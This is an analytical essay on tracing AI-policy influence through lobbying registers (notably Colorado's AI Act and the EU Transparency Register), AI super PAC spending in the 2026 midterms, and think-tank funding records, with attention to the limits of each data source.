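| Meetings published | No | Officials or offices lobbied, but no meeting log | No | Yes, for senior Commission officials and members of Parliament |
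| Sums | Payments per quarter | Fees and expenses per client | Income per client each month | Estimated yearly cost, in bands, for most registrants |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $5,000 per violation | Fines of up to $25,000 or three times the unreported amount | Daily fines for late reports, loss of registration | Removal from the register |

Bill numbers in lobbying reports are most useful while the bills are pending. California's reports for July to September are due at the end of October, after the governor has signed or vetoed that year's bills. Colorado's three-day rule lets opponents, reporters and legislators see who has started lobbying on a bill while they can still respond.

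Of the four, only Colorado required lobbyists to state a position in 2025. New York's legislature passed its main AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, that year, but a lobbying report there could list the bill without revealing which side the filer took. The same is true of California reports. California's committee bill analyses and hearing transcripts can partly fill this gap. The analyses list organisations that wrote in support or opposition, and *Feature Engineering for US State Legislative Hearings* (2021) describes ways to extract speakers' stances from the transcripts. Both sources miss groups that lobby without writing in or testifying.

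The EU does better on meetings, with large exceptions. None of the four systems divides money by bill, so they all have the same splitting problem as the federal totals. Enforcement is weakest in the EU, where the register cannot carry fines because it rests on an agreement between institutions, not on a law. Some member states have their own registers with stronger penalties. Germany can fine a lobbyist up to €50,000 for an intentional violation, and Ireland's penalties include up to two years in prison.

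### When lobbyists must pick a side

When a register records each lobbyist's position on a bill, researchers can sort the lobbyists into camps, track changes of position, and compare what each client wanted with what the legislature passed. For HB25-1212, a 2025 Colorado bill to protect whistleblowers at AI developers, Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* lists the civil liberties group ACLU of Colorado and the AI safety group Encode as supporters and the technology trade group TechNet as an opponent.

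Federal lobbying disclosures have no field for positions on bills, so outsiders have to record them by hand. The transparency group MapLight recorded about 130,000 positions on congressional bills from 2005 to 2018. *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org* (2020) cautions that MapLight's research process affected the coverage and content of the data. A bill that MapLight's staff did not research closely could therefore seem uncontested.

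*CHORUS* (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024) compiles more than 13 million positions that interest groups and individuals took on bills in 17 state legislatures over about 25 years. The data come from legislature websites, some of which publish lobbyists' declared positions while others list who testified or signed in at a hearing. Depending on the state, a recorded position can therefore be a paid lobbyist's legal disclosure or a tick on a sign-in sheet.

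The next step in *CHORUS* was to work out which names belonged to the same organisation. Its supplement explains that perfect matching is extremely difficult because groups misspell their own names, abbreviate them, rename themselves or register under a parent body. If the software fails to merge two spellings, one company appears as two allies that always agree. If it merges two different groups, they appear as one organisation that may contradict itself.

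To find coalitions, Hall and colleagues used a *stochastic block model*, a statistical method that groups the members of a network by their pattern of connections. Suppose TechNet and a chamber of commerce both oppose the same ten bills, while the ACLU and a union support eight of them. The method would tend to put the first pair in one block and the second pair in another, using only their positions on the bills. The Institute at Brown for Environment and Society (2024) describes a free public website that maps these coalitions.

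The paper demonstrates the data and the method but does not estimate influence. CHORUS can show that two groups often take the same side, but not that either of them changed a bill. Garlick's *Interest Group Lobbying and Partisan Polarization in the United States* comes closer to measuring outcomes by testing how lobbying relates to roll-call votes, using Colorado's register among other sources. Selection is still a problem, because lobbyists may choose bills that would have divided the parties anyway.

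### Colorado's AI Act in the register

Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first broad state law on discrimination by AI systems. It required developers and large businesses using AI to take reasonable steps against discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing, insurance and health care, to assess risks regularly and to publish detailed disclosures. State Senator Robert Rodriguez and other sponsors introduced it on April 10, 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it 37 days later.

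FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, a third-party copy of the register's entries on the bill, contains 235 entries covering about 90 clients and 120 lobbyist names. FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems*, an early copy of the entries on a 2025 bill to rewrite the act, contains 47 entries.

| Registered position | Entries on the 2024 act | Early entries on the 2025 rewrite |
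|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 5 |
| Amending | 123 | 32 |
| Monitoring | 79 | 10 |
| Opposing | 30 | 0 |
| None given | 2 | 0 |

The entries overstate the number of people lobbying. Colorado lists a lobbying firm and its staff separately, so TechNet's one firm accounts for five entries in 2024. A lobbyist who changes position gets a new entry, and Amazon appears under three different names. The "monitoring" entries also distort any ranking of bills by number of clients. Axios' *The most lobbied bills at the Colorado Capitol this session* (2026) put a worker safety bill first because more than 200 organisations had hired lobbyists to track it, though an organisation can track a bill without trying to influence it.

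The advocacy group Consumer Reports was the only registered supporter of the 2024 act. Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and Uber registered their position as "amending", as did hospitals, banks and insurers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear in the register. The act covered AI used in decisions on jobs, loans and medical care, so the companies that would use it had as much at stake as the companies that build it.

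The groups registered as opposing included four unions, six chambers of commerce and business alliances, three trade associations and the phone company Verizon. The unions and the chambers almost certainly wanted different things. Both the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce testified against the bill at a 2024 hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. In 2025 the AFL-CIO registered in favour of the rewrite while the Colorado Chamber of Commerce sought amendments, which suggests that the unions had not objected to regulation itself. Adding up the 30 "opposing" entries would group the two sides together.

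The dates are more informative. On May 4, 2024, the day a House committee adopted two amendments, the AFL-CIO's lobbyists moved from opposing to amending, and on May 6 to monitoring. Two other unions dropped their opposition between May 6 and May 8. The amendments may have satisfied the unions, or the unions may have seen that the bill would pass and not wanted to lose. The register has no field for reasons. Its entries on positions can also be inconsistent, since the AFL-CIO's in-house lobbyist left the old entries open and ended up listed under all three positions at once.

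The large "amending" group is harder to interpret. It could include a hospital that wanted one definition clarified and a company that wanted the bill's main duties removed. Opposition to the bill looks limited if researchers code "amending" as neutral, but nearly universal if they code it as opposition. The register does not record what each client asked for, so researchers can't use it to link any of the nine amendments the legislature adopted to a lobbyist.

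Some lobbying on the act left no entry. BSA, a software trade association, wrote to a Senate committee chair about the bill on April 24 (BSA, 2024), but it is not among the registered clients. In December BSA submitted a copy of the act marked up with its proposed edits. That document is probably more useful for tracing influence than any of the 235 entries, because its exact wording can be compared with later drafts.

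### The delay of 2025

Polis had signed the act with reservations, and in August 2025 he put it on the agenda of a special session. Rodriguez, by then Senate majority leader, proposed a rewrite centred on transparency. Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, quotes an Axios analysis of state records that found more than 100 companies and organisations had hired roughly 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill.

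*The big winner of the special session?* (Bzdek, 2025) attributed all 150 lobbyists registered on the bill to the tech industry and noted that they outnumbered the state's 100 legislators. But the early entries on the same bill include the ACLU, the AFL-CIO, a reproductive rights group, an association of county governments and an airline. The tech industry had a large share of the lobbyists, but nobody can tell how large from a count of everyone who registered.

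Rodriguez made concessions and seemed to have a deal by Sunday night, but it collapsed by Monday, mainly over how far developers and the businesses using their systems should be liable for discrimination. Rodriguez then replaced the whole rewrite of the act with a delay of its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The Senate passed the delay 35–0 and the House 48–14, according to FastDemocracy.

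Rodriguez blamed big technology companies' objections to liability. Yet none of the early entries is marked "opposing", because the companies and trade groups that wanted a different text had registered as "amending", a label that can evidently hide serious opposition.

Bzdek thought the tech industry was the session's biggest winner. Simon saw no victory, because the act's supporters had already offered a three-month delay and the act kept all its duties. Simon has the better case if the outcome is measured against that offer. But the delay also carried the act into another legislative session, which mattered far more than the extra weeks.

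### The replacement of 2026

Polis convened a working group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The group's meetings were not fully public, and it released a draft in March 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, reports that the bill introduced in May was virtually identical to that draft, except that it cut the time companies had to fix an alleged violation before facing enforcement from up to 90 days to 60, and ended this right in 2030.

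The public part of the process was brief. The bill appeared on May 1 and passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law requires developers to give businesses technical documentation. Businesses must tell people when they use an automated system in an important decision, explain its role after an adverse outcome and offer human review. The law drops the 2024 act's requirements to prevent discrimination and assess risks.

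A register organised by bill is poorly suited to this sequence, because the important bargaining took place among people the governor had brought together, before there was a bill number to register against. The working group's membership list matters more here than the lobbying entries, and it includes a consumer health advocate and the president of the state chamber.

Rodriguez told a committee that the 2024 act could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" spent on the issue. Lobbying records can't show whether this is true, because Colorado lobbyists report income by client, not by bill. The statewide total, a record $69.6 million in 2023–24 according to Axios' *Capitol Pulse* (2024), covers all subjects, including oil and housing. The act faced other pressure too. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over it, and in April the state attorney general agreed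 to suspend enforcement. President Trump had signed an order against state AI regulation, and Rodriguez also cited the administration's change of direction. Polis had wanted revisions from the start.

Estimating the lobbyists' influence requires knowing what the legislature would have done without the lobbying, given the same lawsuit, order and governor. Some weakening seems likely even then. Axios reports that the Colorado Chamber claims to have defeated 13 of the 15 bills it opposed in 2026. That is a high rate of preference attainment, but it does not measure how many of the 13 would have failed without the chamber.

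Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, confirmed in late November that its replacement starts on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions. Lobbying has meanwhile shifted to the proposed rules for applying the new law. In October, technology, banking and other business groups pressed the state's attorney general to revisit them, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

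### The EU register under audit

The EU Transparency Register covers the European Parliament, the Council (which represents national governments) and the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. A 2024 report by the European Court of Auditors found the register useful but incomplete. At the Commission, lobbyists had to register before meeting commissioners, their close staff and directors-general, the top civil servants. They could meet lower-ranking staff without registering, including the heads of unit whose teams do much of the drafting. Emails and spontaneous meetings fell outside the rules, and the Commission did not count one-to-one phone calls as meetings.

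Checks on the register's data were patchy. The secretariat, with the equivalent of 10 full-time staff, reviewed about a third of registrants each year from 2019 to 2022. It removed an average of 990 a year after quality checks or missed updates, but only six removals followed complaints and investigations. The auditors sampled 100 registrants and found weaknesses in how the secretariat had checked them. They chose registrants with signs of trouble, such as blank mandatory fields, so the sample's error rate doesn't represent the whole register. The European Court of Auditors' *Lobbying lawmakers EU audit reveals transparency blind spots* also reports that the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions, faulted the secretariat for not carrying out meaningful investigations.

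A loophole complicates comparisons between companies and advocacy groups because registrants choose their own category, which determines what they must disclose about money. Of 3,529 registrants that called themselves NGOs, networks or similar, 1,207 declared that they represented only their own or their members' interests, and so did not have to disclose their funding sources. Some of these declarations may be accurate, but researchers tracing who pays for AI advocacy in Brussels will find no funding sources listed for about a third of these groups.

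Both institutions have since widened their rules on meetings. Since November 2023, all members of the Parliament and their assistants have had to publish scheduled meetings with lobbyists, though on members' own pages rather than the register's website. In January 2025 the Commission extended its rules to all staff in management posts. Neither change helps much in tracking lobbying on the AI Act, because negotiators reached a deal on it in December 2023.

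The register has no field for policy positions, so researchers look for them elsewhere. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) describes a project that used the register to find lobby groups' websites and downloaded their public documents. In a hand-checked sample of 200 documents, only about a quarter contained policy positions, and the rest included product brochures and user manuals. The researchers then compared position papers with members' speeches and amendments, and checked the resulting links against retweets and recorded meetings. A match in wording is a good reason to investigate further, but it can also arise when a politician and a lobby group already agree.

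Most totals for the technology industry's lobbying spending come from two watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and the German group LobbyControl. In October 2025 they put the yearly spending declared by digital companies and associations at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. The total grew by 34 percent, but the number of registrants also rose, from 651 to 733, so average declared spending grew by about 19 percent. These sums are the registrants' own estimates. They cover every digital issue, from competition law to privacy, so spending on AI cannot be separated out.

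LobbyControl's *EU Lobbyreport 2024* (2024) argues that money determines how persistently a group can track a law and whether it can afford an office near the institutions. This is plausible, but it concerns a group's capacity to lobby. Evidence of what a company asked for usually has to come from other documents. For example, OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act came to light through papers that the Commission released under freedom-of-information rules.

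## Election spending and win rates

Lobbying registers cover attempts to persuade people who already hold office, but companies and advocacy groups also spend money to influence who gets elected. In federal races, this spending leaves a record at the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms. Molly White is an independent writer who runs a tracker of election spending by the crypto and AI industries.

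### What the FEC records contain

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It must name its donors. According to the FEC's filing instructions, when it pays for an advert about a candidate, it must also report the payee, the amount, the purpose and which candidate the advert supports or opposes. It reports larger payments within 48 hours, so journalists can track the spending during a race. These records also avoid the splitting problem in lobbying data, because the super PAC assigns each payment to a candidate.

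The donor field is much less useful when the donor is a nonprofit. Two rival networks dominated AI spending in 2026. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, lists its donors. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), published by the investigative group Bellingcat, puts the network's funding at $125 million, from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has three super PACs that received $24.3 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

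One of those donors, Anthropic, is publicly known because it announced its gifts, which total $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. If the nonprofit complied, the $24.3 million came from other donors, whom the FEC filings do not name. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic's money can cover the nonprofit's other work and free up other donors' gifts for elections.

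Payees can be just as hard to identify. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed an FEC complaint against Leading the Future's two spending arms, Think Big (for Democratic races) and American Mission (for Republican races). According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big paid 96.8 percent of its money to one newly formed company, and American Mission paid 94.4 percent to another. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both companies registered on the same day and listed mail centers as their addresses.

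Federal law forbids committees to use shell companies to hide the vendors that do the work. The watchdog's complaint alleges that these two committees did so, but that is not a ruling that they broke the law. Either way, researchers can't see who made the adverts, which makes it harder to check whether a super PAC shares consultants with the campaigns it must not coordinate with. By late October, Leading the Future had paid more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Intercept.

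The FEC form has no field for the policy a spender wants. Adverts often don't help, because many never mention AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Leading the Future's money had paid for one advert praising a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also tailored their adverts to each party's voters. A candidate's win after a campaign like this is weak evidence of what voters think of AI rules. To learn what the spender wants, researchers have to look at its public statements. Leading the Future's statements are clear enough that its donors want one national framework that overrides state AI laws, as *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes.

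### Adding up the money

White's $79 million covers all the AI-focused super PACs, including those that want more regulation, so it doesn't measure industry spending against AI rules. Newsweek's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives a narrower figure of a little over $29 million, which covers spending on candidates by groups that promote AI and leaves out nonprofits. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives the largest figure, over $180 million, but this is what AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and nonprofits, and some of that money never reached a race.

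Adding a parent group's spending to that of its arms counts the transfers between them twice. For example, Koltai reports that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by the eve of the election, of which $40 million went to its arms, Think Big and American Mission.

Even the totals for Leading the Future are inconsistent. Receipts of $125 million and payments of $52 million would leave $73 million, yet the network finished with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Late advertising can't explain the gap, because the network spent only about $10 million on the entire general election. One of the figures is probably incomplete. The post-election reports that committees file in early December should help resolve the discrepancy.

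The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and $8.5 million on the general election by the end of October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). By Sledge's count, 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan reports that most of Leading the Future's general election money went to safe seats.

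### The Bores primary

Sledge found that groups spent $21.3 million of the primary money on a single contest, the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. They spent it for or against Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-authored New York's RAISE Act. After the election, Stan reported that Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million supporting him, a total of roughly $23 million. Fortune (2026) gives $27 million because it also counts other groups that favour AI safety.

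This one race distorts the national totals. White found that AI super PACs spent $50.2 million to the benefit of Democrats and $28.8 million to the benefit of Republicans, but appears to count attacks on one Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats. If so, removing Stan's $23 million leaves about $27 million for Democrats, slightly less than for Republicans.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who took 39 percent of the vote. In a tally of win rates, this counts as a win for Leading the Future and an expensive loss for Public First. The effect of either side's money is much harder to determine. Just before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Bores had gained support after the attacks began. If so, Leading the Future may have strengthened him, and he lost for other reasons. It is also possible that he would have won if neither network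 had spent anything.

The policy gain for Leading the Future looks small as well. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and promised on election night not to take cues from either company. If Lasher votes on AI bills as Bores would have, the $8.1 million had no effect on those votes, though it may have changed who holds the seat.

### Why a win rate misleads

Super PACs often report the share of their candidates who won. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main network and the model for the AI networks, claimed 86 wins in 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) splits the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. These counts total 84 wins in 92 races, slightly fewer than Fairshake's. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake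 spent went on candidates who lost.

A network can raise its win rate cheaply by spending on safe races. In White's data, 26 seats each drew about $150,000 from crypto super PACs. A network that had won 10 of 18 close races could spend that amount on each of 26 safe races, $3.9 million in total, and report 36 wins in 44 races, or 82 percent, even though the added spending changed no results.

Ten out of 18 isn't impressive, because someone who picked sides in 18 even contests by tossing a coin would get at least 10 right about 41 percent of the time.

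A better score compares each result with a forecast. If *o* is 1 when the network's candidate wins and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the candidate's chance of winning before the network spent anything, then the network's surplus is the sum of *o* − *p* over all its races. A win by a candidate with a 95 percent chance adds only 0.05. This score applies Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness to elections. It can mislead in practice because forecasters may already expect the spending when they set *p*, and a network with good private polling can pick candidates who are stronger than the forecasts suggest.

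### The same split for the AI networks

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the day after the election. Most of the money was crypto's, including $64 million in the Ohio Senate race alone, so that record is a poor guide to AI. Five of the 12 races involved one of the two AI networks. With the Bores primary they give seven bets:

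| Bet | Network | Goal met where it spent? | Goal met by November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.1 million against Alex Bores, NY-12 primary | Leading the Future | Yes | Yes |
| $4.8 million for Darline Graham, South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | No | No |
| $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, NC-1 primary | Leading the Future | Yes | No |
| $15 million for Alex Bores, NY-12 primary | Public First | No | No |
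| $960,000 for Rhett Marques, AL-2 primary | Public First | Yes | No |
| $600,000 against Gabe Evans, CO-8 | Public First | Yes | Yes |
| $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, Nebraska Senate primary | Public First | Yes | Yes |

The two columns differ because a candidate can win a primary and lose in November. White's tracker scores primary spending by who won the primary (White, *Election results*). By that rule, Leading the Future met its goal in two of three cases and Public First in three of four. Based on the November results, the counts fall to one of three and two of four.

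The ranking reverses when success is measured by dollars spent. By November, 60 percent of Leading the Future's money in the table had gone to successful bets, compared with 5 percent of Public First's, almost entirely because of the Bores race. Either network could therefore truthfully claim to have outperformed the other. Seven bets are too few to show which did better, and including other close primaries would change the numbers.

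Democrats won both chambers, and that national result matters more to the win rates in the table than either network's choices. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democratic success to voters' opposition to data centers. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the Republican it backed in Alabama also lost. Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million, so the defeat doesn't prove that the money had no effect.

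### Spending as a threat

Defenders of the strategy can reply that its purpose is to attack one legislator visibly enough that others avoid the issue. On this account, the adverts against Bores were aimed mainly at other legislators thinking of sponsoring similar bills. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". White accepts that much of these groups' leverage in Congress rests on fear, and expects that leverage to weaken after the 2026 losses.

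The theory that spending against one politician frightens others is plausible but hard to disprove. If the target loses, that seems to confirm it, and if the target wins, the spender can still say that colleagues were frightened. Even unspent money could work as a threat, so the $20 million left in Leading the Future's account might have influence that advertising records don't show. If it keeps bills from being introduced, that is another example of the second face of power.

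Researchers could test whether the threat of super PAC spending deters legislators by comparing those facing competitive primaries with those who are retiring and have less to fear. They could measure how often each group sponsored AI safety bills before and after the super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. If the threat works, sponsorship should fall more among vulnerable legislators than among retiring ones, and more on AI than on unrelated subjects. Voter opinion complicates the comparison because it turned against the industry over the same period, which may have pushed vulnerable legislators to sponsor more AI safety bills. Interviews and internal emails could help if staff described dropping a provision because of a super PAC.

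The next Congress offers another test. If White is right that the losses reduced the fear, legislators who were quiet on AI should become bolder in 2027. Researchers would need to look for this change within each party, since a Democratic majority will bring more AI bills to a vote even if the fear hasn't changed.

Sledge suggested to the Intercept that the safe-seat money may serve the less dramatic purpose of buying "a few friends in Congress" who can stop regulation. If so, the spender should gain access to lawmakers, and political scientists have tested a version of that prediction.

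### Two studies that isolate an effect of money

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a field experiment in which a political organisation tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members in those districts. The proposed attendees had all donated to campaigns, and the organisation randomly chose which offices to tell. Offices that were told made senior policymakers available three to four times as often as the others.

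Randomisation removes the selection problem. Offices in the two groups were alike on average, as were the people asking to meet them, so the difference in access came from what the offices knew about the donations. The experiment shows that money can buy access, but it did not measure whether any legislator then changed a vote.

Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020), in *Quid Pro Quo?*, looked for the financial payoff. They compared listed US companies that had given to candidates who narrowly won with companies that had given to candidates who narrowly lost, across congressional, gubernatorial and state legislative elections. When a race is decided by a handful of votes, which side wins is close to chance, so the two sets of companies should be similar in other respects. The effect of interest is

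*τ* = average return to companies whose candidate just won − average return to companies whose candidate just lost

where the return is the change in the company's share price. If winners repay their donors, investors should expect it, and *τ* should be positive. The researchers found no evidence that it was. They also checked whether donors' share prices rose during Senate campaigns as betting markets became more confident that the candidate would win, and again found no benefit on average.

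The two results are compatible because a donor can get a meeting without gaining anything from it. Many companies in the second study probably already had access through their lobbyists, so one more friendly winner added little. Small favours would also be undetectable in share prices. A concession worth $10 million to a company worth $100 billion is 0.01 percent of its value, much less than the share price's ordinary daily movement.

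Both studies concern donations to campaigns, so applying them to AI super PACs takes some caution. Federal law caps a corporate PAC's donations at $5,000 per candidate per election, whereas Leading the Future spent more than 1,600 times that against Bores. The second study also can't rule out the fear theory. If spending makes every legislator more cautious, companies that backed losers benefit as much as companies that backed winners, so subtracting one group's gains from the other's cancels the effect.

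## Tracing think-tank funding

Unlike super PACs, think tanks do not have to name their donors. A think tank is a research organisation that publishes policy analysis and tries to get officials to use it. Its staff testify at hearings, write questions for legislators to ask and sometimes help draft bills, according to *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a 2025 brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. Much of this work happens before there is a bill to name in a lobbying filing. To find out who paid for it, an investigator has to combine several incomplete records.

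### Following the money, record by record

A think tank's annual report or donor page is the obvious place to start. Only a few institutions publish the exact sum each donor gave. Most sort donors into bands, and the top band often has no upper limit. The Council on Foreign Relations puts its largest corporate members in a $100,000 category, so a company that gave $100,000 is listed the same way as one that gave $10 million. Many lists also include anonymous donors. The Brookings Institution received just under $4 million from nine anonymous donors in 2023, though its policy allows anonymity only for individuals and foundations. Some institutions replace last year's list with the new one, so records of older gifts survive only in web archives.

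The next record is Form 990, the annual return that US nonprofits file with the Internal Revenue Service. The Journalist's Resource points reporters to copies at GuideStar and ProPublica. A think tank's return shows how much it received in contributions, and although the public copy leaves out the donors' names, the total can be used to check the donor list. If a return shows $20 million in contributions and the bands on the donor list add up to between $12 million and $17 million, at least $3 million came from donors not on the list.

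Foundations file returns too, and theirs name the recipients. A grant schedule (Schedule I) lists grants above $5,000, so an investigator can search funders' returns for the think tank's name. The search finds only funders that file such returns. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a study of corporate giving, leaves out companies' direct gifts and executives' personal gifts because nobody can trace them.

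A *donor-advised fund* also hides the donor. An executive gives $1 million to a public charity that runs such funds, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends that the charity send the money to an AI policy institute. The charity's grant schedule lists the institute as the recipient, but the public sees only the charity as the source.

Tax returns also disclose gifts long after they are made. A nonprofit that uses the calendar year has until mid-May to file for the previous year, and can extend that to mid-November. A gift made in January 2026 may first show up in a return filed in November 2027, ten months after the end of the Congress it was meant to influence.

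Some foundations publish their own grant databases, which are faster and more informative. One Ford Foundation entry, for example, gives the purpose and end date of a $200,000 grant approved in November 2023 as core support for an AI policy working group. The recipient is the Institute for Advanced Study, but its legal name in the entry also includes "Louis Bamberger and Mrs. Felix Fuld Foundation", so an exact-match search for the shorter name would miss it. Publishing these databases is voluntary, and each funder decides what to include.

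Government money can reach think tanks indirectly. The Intercept (2021) reported that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) had received part of a $769 million Pentagon contract as a subcontractor of the defence firm Alion Science. The watchdog group Tech Inquiry had spotted the contract.

The last record, the "Truth in Testimony" form, covers individual experts, who must fill it in before testifying to a House committee. When Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute testified in 2023 about a Pentagon plan for swarms of autonomous drones, Clark's form listed three defence companies with a stake in the subject as funders. Many witnesses ignore the requirement, though, and some avoid it by testifying in a personal capacity. The Senate has no such form. The 21 witnesses in Leach's study of AI hearings all spoke to a Senate subcommittee, so none had to file one.

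### The Quincy tracker

The Quincy Institute has collected much of this data on foreign-policy think tanks. Its Think Tank Funding Tracker began in January 2025 with 50 institutions, mostly from a ranking by the website Academic Influence, and now covers 75. According to its methodology page, the tracker records money from foreign governments, the US government and defence contractors. It uses only information that think tanks publish or supply, so the Alion subcontract would count only if CSIS had reported it.

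| | 2019–2023, 50 think tanks | 2024, 75 think tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments | over $110 million | over $25 million |
| Defence contractors | over $34.7 million | $7 million |
| Think tanks that disclose no donors | 18 (36%) | 30 (40%) |

The 2024 sums come from the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). The share of think tanks that disclose nothing rose from 36 to 40 percent when 25 were added to the original 50. If none of the original 50 changed its practice, 12 of the newcomers disclose nothing, which accounts for the whole increase, so the rise does not mean that think tanks became more secretive. The US government also gave at least $1.49 billion from 2019 to 2023, but $1.4 billion of that went to the RAND Corporation, which runs research centres for it.

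These totals are minimums, because the tracker counts the low end of each band. Anonymous gifts could add a lot to them, since the 50 think tanks took at least $14 million from unnamed donors in 2023, about twice what the tracker records from defence contractors in an average year.

One ranking lists the Atlantic Council, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Aspen Institute as the top recipients of contractor money in 2024, with Aspen third at $625,000. But *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, an article by the tracker's authors in Quincy's online magazine, Responsible Statecraft, reports that five contractors each gave CSIS at least $250,000 "this year", or at least $1.25 million in total. Either CSIS's contractor money jumped after 2024 or the ranking missed some of it.

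Each think tank also gets a transparency score of up to five stars. Quincy's staff gave Quincy four. The score is based on factual questions, such as whether the donor list includes exact sums, so anyone can check it.

Think tanks may withhold donor information for reasons other than hiding influence, such as fear of political retribution, according to Responsible Statecraft. In a survey by the research network On Think Tanks, 35 percent of North American think tanks disclosed their funding, compared with 67 percent in Asia (*Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?*, 2025).

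For AI policy, the Think Tank Funding Tracker's main weakness is its choice of donors. Its company list consists of the 100 largest defence firms plus nine others, including IBM and the data-analysis company Palantir. Its *All Donors* table lists at least $1.62 million from IBM, $1.03 million from Palantir and $50,000 from the weapons maker Anduril, but nothing from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI or Anthropic, whose gifts the tracker does not collect. It also leaves out private foundations. So it omits most of the money that people argue about in AI policy, and a think tank with no AI donors in the tracker may have several.

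### Who pays for AI policy research

Money from large technology companies is hard to add up because an investigator has to check each think tank's donor list and work with ranges instead of exact amounts. Critics' claims also go beyond the sums they can document. In UnHerd (2025), a Quincy employee argued that experts agree on foreign policy, including the idea that America must beat China at battlefield AI, partly because of the financial interests behind them. Palantir's $1.03 million in think-tank funding is consistent with that argument, since the company sells AI to the military, but it is equally consistent with Palantir choosing experts who already held this view.

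Think tanks generally reply that donors do not influence their work. New America told Responsible Statecraft that its financial supporters do not direct or influence its research "in any way". The America First Policy Institute, which publishes no donor list, said that it takes no money from corporations, governments or foreign entities. Several institutions that disclose nothing told Quincy that their scholars are fully independent. These assurances may be true, but outsiders can test them only by comparing the research with a donor list.

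Grants from the philanthropies that fund AI safety work are better documented. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, a copy of the funder's entry, lists two grants totalling $2,995,207 to GovAI, an organisation that studies how to govern AI.

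Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* openly describes grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and to the Wilson Center as a way to get governments better-informed advice on AI. It also describes paying for scholarships and career advice, which overlap with the fellowships that place people in government. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

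| Funder | Recipient | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Tracked think tanks | At least $1.62 million | Think Tank Funding Tracker |
| Palantir | Tracked think tanks | At least $1.03 million | Think Tank Funding Tracker |
| Coefficient Giving | GovAI | $2,995,207 | Longterm Wiki |
| Coefficient Giving | Redwood Research | $36 million | Stan |
| Ford Foundation | AI policy working group | $200,000 | Ford Foundation |

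The table should not be read as a comparison of who spends more. Philanthropies look larger partly because they publish their grants.

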